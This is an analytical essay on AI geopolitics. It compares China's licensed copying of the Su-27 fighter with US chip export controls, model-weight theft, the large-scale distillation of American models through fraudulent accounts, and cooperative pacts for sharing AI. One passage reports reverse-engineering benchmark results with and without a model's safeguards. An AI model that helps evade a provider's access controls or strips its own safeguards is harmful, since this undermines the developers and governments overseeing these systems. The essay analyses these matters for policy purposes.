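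Chinese designers had long drawn aircraft by hand and tested them in wind tunnels. Computer-aided drawing halved the time they needed for designs and drawings. To predict lift and drag without building a model, they also had to simulate the airflow around the aircraft, which took far more computing power than drawing.

Domino Theory admits that the public evidence for the use of an American supercomputer is circumstantial, although an academic paper claims that Chinese engineers later boasted of it. The JH-7 programme began in the 1980s, but Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, dates the main relaxations of American controls to 1993 and 1995. American computers could therefore hardly have helped to start the programme, though they could have helped to refine the aircraft later.

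The evidence that the United States lost track of the computers is much stronger. An American official counted 47 American supercomputers in China in April 1997, and two months later there were reports of hundreds. Some buyers had ordered machines just below the legal limit and then added processors. The Republican majority on a Senate subcommittee complained that officials had not checked any of them before or after export. China said the computers were for weather forecasting, earthquake research and other science.

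More recent evidence points to the same kind of risk. In 2021 the US government blacklisted the chip designer Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations to keep American technology out of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, according to a report republished by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021). *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, examines thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. In May 2025 one military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. Other units wanted systems that would control groups of drones or support cyberattacks using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had trained them on American-designed chips.

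These documents are requests, so they do not prove that the military received the chips. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot judge how widely the military uses them. Many of the notices also require Chinese technology. A laboratory that wants sixteen H100s evidently trusts American chips for some purposes, although Huang has argued that the Chinese military would not rely on them because it could not trust them. Export controls are unlikely to stop such a small purchase, but they have a better chance of limiting the tens of thousands of chips that civilian companies use to train the models the military later adopts.

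The comparison with the JH-7 requires fewer assumptions than the comparison with the J-11B. It holds even if China never learns to make advanced chips and keeps depending on Nvidia for decades. It still requires that refusing to sell China the chips would leave it with noticeably less computing power, and Huawei's output figures suggest that it would.

### Remote access and the bills in Congress

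A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre cannot take them apart, but it can train the same models as if it owned them. Renting therefore avoids the risk of copying but carries about the same risk from use as a sale. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for sales to five more countries.

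Congress has been considering several bills that would put such limits into law. Feith described the main ones in June 2026:

| Bill | What it would restrict |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Exports of the most capable AI chips, with notice to Congress before sensitive licences |
| MATCH Act | Sales of chipmaking equipment, including by allied countries |
| Remote Access Security Act | Renting controlled chips through cloud services |
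| Chip Security Act | Smuggling, through technical measures that chipmakers would have to add |

The MATCH Act most directly addresses the danger of training a competitor. By 12 November, the Remote Access Security Act had passed the House, and Patel, Doug and colleagues (*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, 2026) expected it or a similar law to advance. They support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones would damage American interests.

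China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the new rule. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling the dispute over chips (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The two governments have until 10 January 2027 to extend their trade truce (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026).

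## The argument applied to AI models

An AI model is much easier to copy than a chip or a fighter, because it consists mainly of a file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A copy works as well as the original from the first day, whereas Shenyang needed several years and Russian instructors to build the Su-27's airframe well.

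But the weights do not show how the developer produced them. To train a better model, a rival also needs suitable data, the right methods and staff who know from practice what works. A rival with only the weights is like an air force that can copy its Su-27s at no cost but has no design office.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The current dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

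### Five ways to gain from a rival's model

| Form of access | What the rival gets | Can the developer withdraw it? | Closest part of the Su-27 story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access over the internet | Answers, but not the weights | Yes, at once | Engine deliveries, which Russia could have stopped |
| Licensed weights on the customer's machines | A working copy, under contract | Only if the customer complies or technical locks hold | The production licence and its limits |
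| Openly released weights | A working copy, for everyone | No | None |
| Distillation | Some of the abilities, in the rival's own model | No, but the developer can block further use | Reverse engineering of the withheld systems |
| Theft of weights | A working copy | No | None |

Paid access gives the supplier the most control. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could deploy them. Anthropic then disabled both models worldwide, according to Freifeld's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

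Licensing a model's weights to a rival would recreate Russia's problem with the Su-27 contract. The developer could forbid copying and set an end date, but a customer that ignored the terms would still have a working model. The customer would gain less skill than Shenyang did, unless the developer also trained the customer's staff.

Theft is a greater danger with models than with aircraft. China stole large amounts of data on American stealth fighters but still needed decades to build its own. In testimony to a House committee, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) points out that a thief could use stolen model weights immediately, while stolen trade secrets often take considerable work to exploit. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets, including information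 on how Google ran its AI data centres. Those trade secrets resemble the Su-27's manufacturing documents, which were of little use until Shenyang's workers learned to apply them.

The comparison with aircraft also fails because a model that writes software can help a rival build the next model, whereas a Su-27 could not help Shenyang's engineers design its successor. American security agencies say that the Chinese developer MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Access to a model can therefore speed up a competitor even if it reveals nothing about how the model works.

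### The accusations of distillation

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese developers of using Claude anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The company says it identified the developers from network addresses and account data, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

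OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a memo to the same House committee that month. In June, Freifeld reported, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges, or about 640,000 a day, through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, puts the combined total at 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. It cautions that these are Anthropic's own counts. The counts measure how much the companies used Claude and give little indication of how much the companies' own models improved. DeepSeek, whose cheap R1 model shook the technology industry in January 2025, accounts for about 0.3 percent of the total.

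In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named StepFun and Z.AI as well as the four companies that Anthropic had accused, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

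Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. Two of those listed, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used these two for later versions, but not for the R1 that caused alarm in January 2025.

Alibaba did not respond when Reuters and the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, asked about Anthropic's accusation. The Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). On 9 September, China's Commerce Ministry called the American agencies' claims groundless, said that developers everywhere use distillation,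 and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, but the companies are also accused of using fraudulent accounts, which this defense does not address. Its complaint about missing evidence had some support outside the Chinese government. In July, researchers told the South China Morning Post that there was no evidence for American claims that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). Two months later, the agencies said that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

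American export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune. Developers can watch for suspicious use and close accounts, but otherwise rely on terms of service that a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard opposing views on 16 April 2026. Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said that Chinese AI development was "largely founded on the distillation of frontier American AI models". He noted that the best Chinese models had stayed about seven months behind the best American ones, and argued that independent research would be very unlikely to produce such a steady lag.

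But a steady lag could have other causes. Chinese developers read the same published research as their American competitors and have fewer chips, so they might trail by a similar interval without distilling anything. The lag has also varied when measured by test scores. Using an index of many benchmarks, SCSP estimates that the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

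Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified at the same hearing, said distillation was a serious problem but did not fully explain China's progress. He argued that it can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese developers have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. DeepSeek found a way to reduce the computing and memory a model needs to relate the parts of a text to one another, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot developed another efficient design for very long texts. Chan attributed the small gap between the two countries to these innovations, distillation, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

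Chan's explanation is more convincing. Turning another model's answers into a competitive model takes considerable skill, and the Chinese companies' technical papers show that they have it. Anthropic also claims less than Mahmood or the agencies do, since it says only that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The J-11B was also partly a copy and partly China's own work.

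China also gives away much of the AI it develops, and American companies have benefited from it in a way that Sukhoi did not from the J-11B. Many Chinese companies release their models' weights openly, often with detailed technical reports, while most of the top American models are available only as a paid service. Chan told the committee that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are also building products on Chinese open models.

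### Whether copying is getting easier again

Gilli and Gilli cited the growth of software as one reason countries could no longer copy advanced weapons quickly. AI is weakening that protection. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that the law has long tolerated reverse engineering because it was slow and expensive, which gave the original maker time to profit before competitors caught up.

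Proponents of the argument cite SRE-Bench, a test that gives AI models standard tools and asks them to analyse unfamiliar programs compiled into machine code, the form in which companies usually ship software to customers. GPT-5.5 fully solved 4 percent of the tasks. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9 percent at a cost of about $13.50 per program, even though it refused some tasks. Without its safeguards, it solved 88 percent on the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four attempts.

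Hobbyists have seen the same change. A group of enthusiasts spent nearly two years reconstructing the code of a Zelda video game. In 2026, one developer used teams of AI agents to do the same for a Call of Duty game in about three months.

Developers can also copy what a program does without seeing its code. PhotoCraft, an imitation of Adobe Photoshop built from public specifications and observed behaviour, correctly displayed 146 of 170 test files after about two weeks, but its makers thought it only 25 to 35 percent ready for daily professional use. Distillation similarly copies a model's behaviour and may miss whatever the copier did not think to test.

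Mandel and colleagues deal only with digital products. Their findings suggest that a country that obtained a fighter's flight-control software could now analyse it much faster than before, but not that it could make the metal parts of a jet engine. They also note that code kept on a vendor's servers stays hidden, because outsiders can observe only how the service responds. The leading American models have this protection. Easier reverse engineering therefore makes it riskier to put valuable software in a product sold to a rival, but does much less to expose a model that customers reach over the internet.

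### Sharing in return for restraint

The argument against licensing assumes that the seller loses when a rival learns. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes conditions under which a leader would benefit from sharing some of its discoveries if the rival stopped pursuing the most dangerous technology.

Their mathematical model has two countries, a leader and a laggard, separated by a gap in AI knowledge. In each period, each country decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, a discovery produces "transformative AI", which gives the country that reaches it a lasting advantage and does lasting harm to the other. The leader can also share some of its knowledge with the laggard.

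Under the proposed pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts researching, both return to the race permanently.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research costs a state 1 unit per period, and each state that does research causes expected accident costs of 0.25 to both. In a race both states do research, so each has costs of 1.5. Under the pact only the leader does research, so its costs fall to 1.25 and the laggard's to 0.25. Sharing reduces the leader's gain from a discovery, which is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone but only 0.45 to each state once both have it. The leader accepts this loss if the danger of losing the race is great enough.

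Whether both sides agree to the pact depends on how many discoveries the leader is ahead. In the same example, the pact works only with a gap of two. With a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and with a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers not to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

The effect depends on the other values. If the harm from losing the race were 1 per period instead of 4, the leader in this example would not share at any gap. When ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without any deal. No gap produces an agreement if those advances are worth a great deal.

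The pact can hold without a court to enforce it because each side would lose by breaking it. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard remains close enough to resume the race, and the laggard holds back because racing would end its steady supply of knowledge. Paying the laggard to stay out can also work, but in some cases only sharing does. A laggard that receives money falls further behind until it can no longer credibly threaten to race, and the leader stops paying. A laggard that expects this will refuse the deal at the outset.

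Paid access to a model would probably have the same weakness. Stafford and Trager briefly mention it as another way to compensate the laggard, but it would let the laggard use the technology without learning much about it. The supplier could also end access whenever it wanted, which makes access the safest thing to sell but gives a rival little reason to concede anything in return.

Russia's contract had none of these safeguards. Once Shenyang could build the airframe, cancelling the remaining kits did it little harm. China had also accepted limits only on how it built the Su-27, and had never agreed to stop developing its own fighters. A continuing supply of newer Russian designs might have given China more reason to respect the contract.

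Applying the pact to AI would be difficult. Ordinary advances in AI are commercially valuable, which may put the real competition in the range where no deal works. Stafford and Trager also leave open how governments would measure a unit of research. They find that a pact can sometimes survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is researching in secret, but mainly when transformative AI is far off or accidents would do serious damage. A pact would be easier to reach if Chan is right that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching human-level AI first, because China might then accept less in return for giving up that race. However, DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk of wanting to win it.

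The historical precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager point out that about 40 countries can build nuclear weapons but only nine have them. Alliances also discouraged many countries from building the bomb. But some studies cited in the paper found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, as critics of the Su-27 licence would expect. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

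### Sharing only what makes a technology safer

Rivals have also shared safety techniques without asking for restraint in return. From 1994 to 2005, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear warheads from theft and accidents. Their work helped Russia build an automated system for tracking the location and condition of its warheads. The scientists had known one another for years, and the Americans could warn against approaches that would fail without describing their own equipment.

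A smaller exchange with China ran from 1994 to 1999. American scientists taught their Chinese counterparts how to guard and account for nuclear material, and the two sides built a model storage facility in Beijing with American cameras, locks and metal detectors. Officials approved the topics in advance and checked the backgrounds of Chinese participants. A Chinese institute was also cautious and declined a joint experiment on detecting nuclear tests, apparently because the results could have revealed the power of China's past explosions.

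These exchanges were safer than the Su-27 licence because making a storeroom more secure does not improve the bombs inside it. The closest equivalent for AI is probably helping to protect model weights from criminals and terrorists. Safety is harder to separate from capability in training methods, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a military.

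Even a well-designed exchange can be politically fragile. In 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox alleged that China had used the laboratory visits to steal nuclear secrets. Later academic assessments rejected many of the committee's claims, but by then the programme with China had ended.
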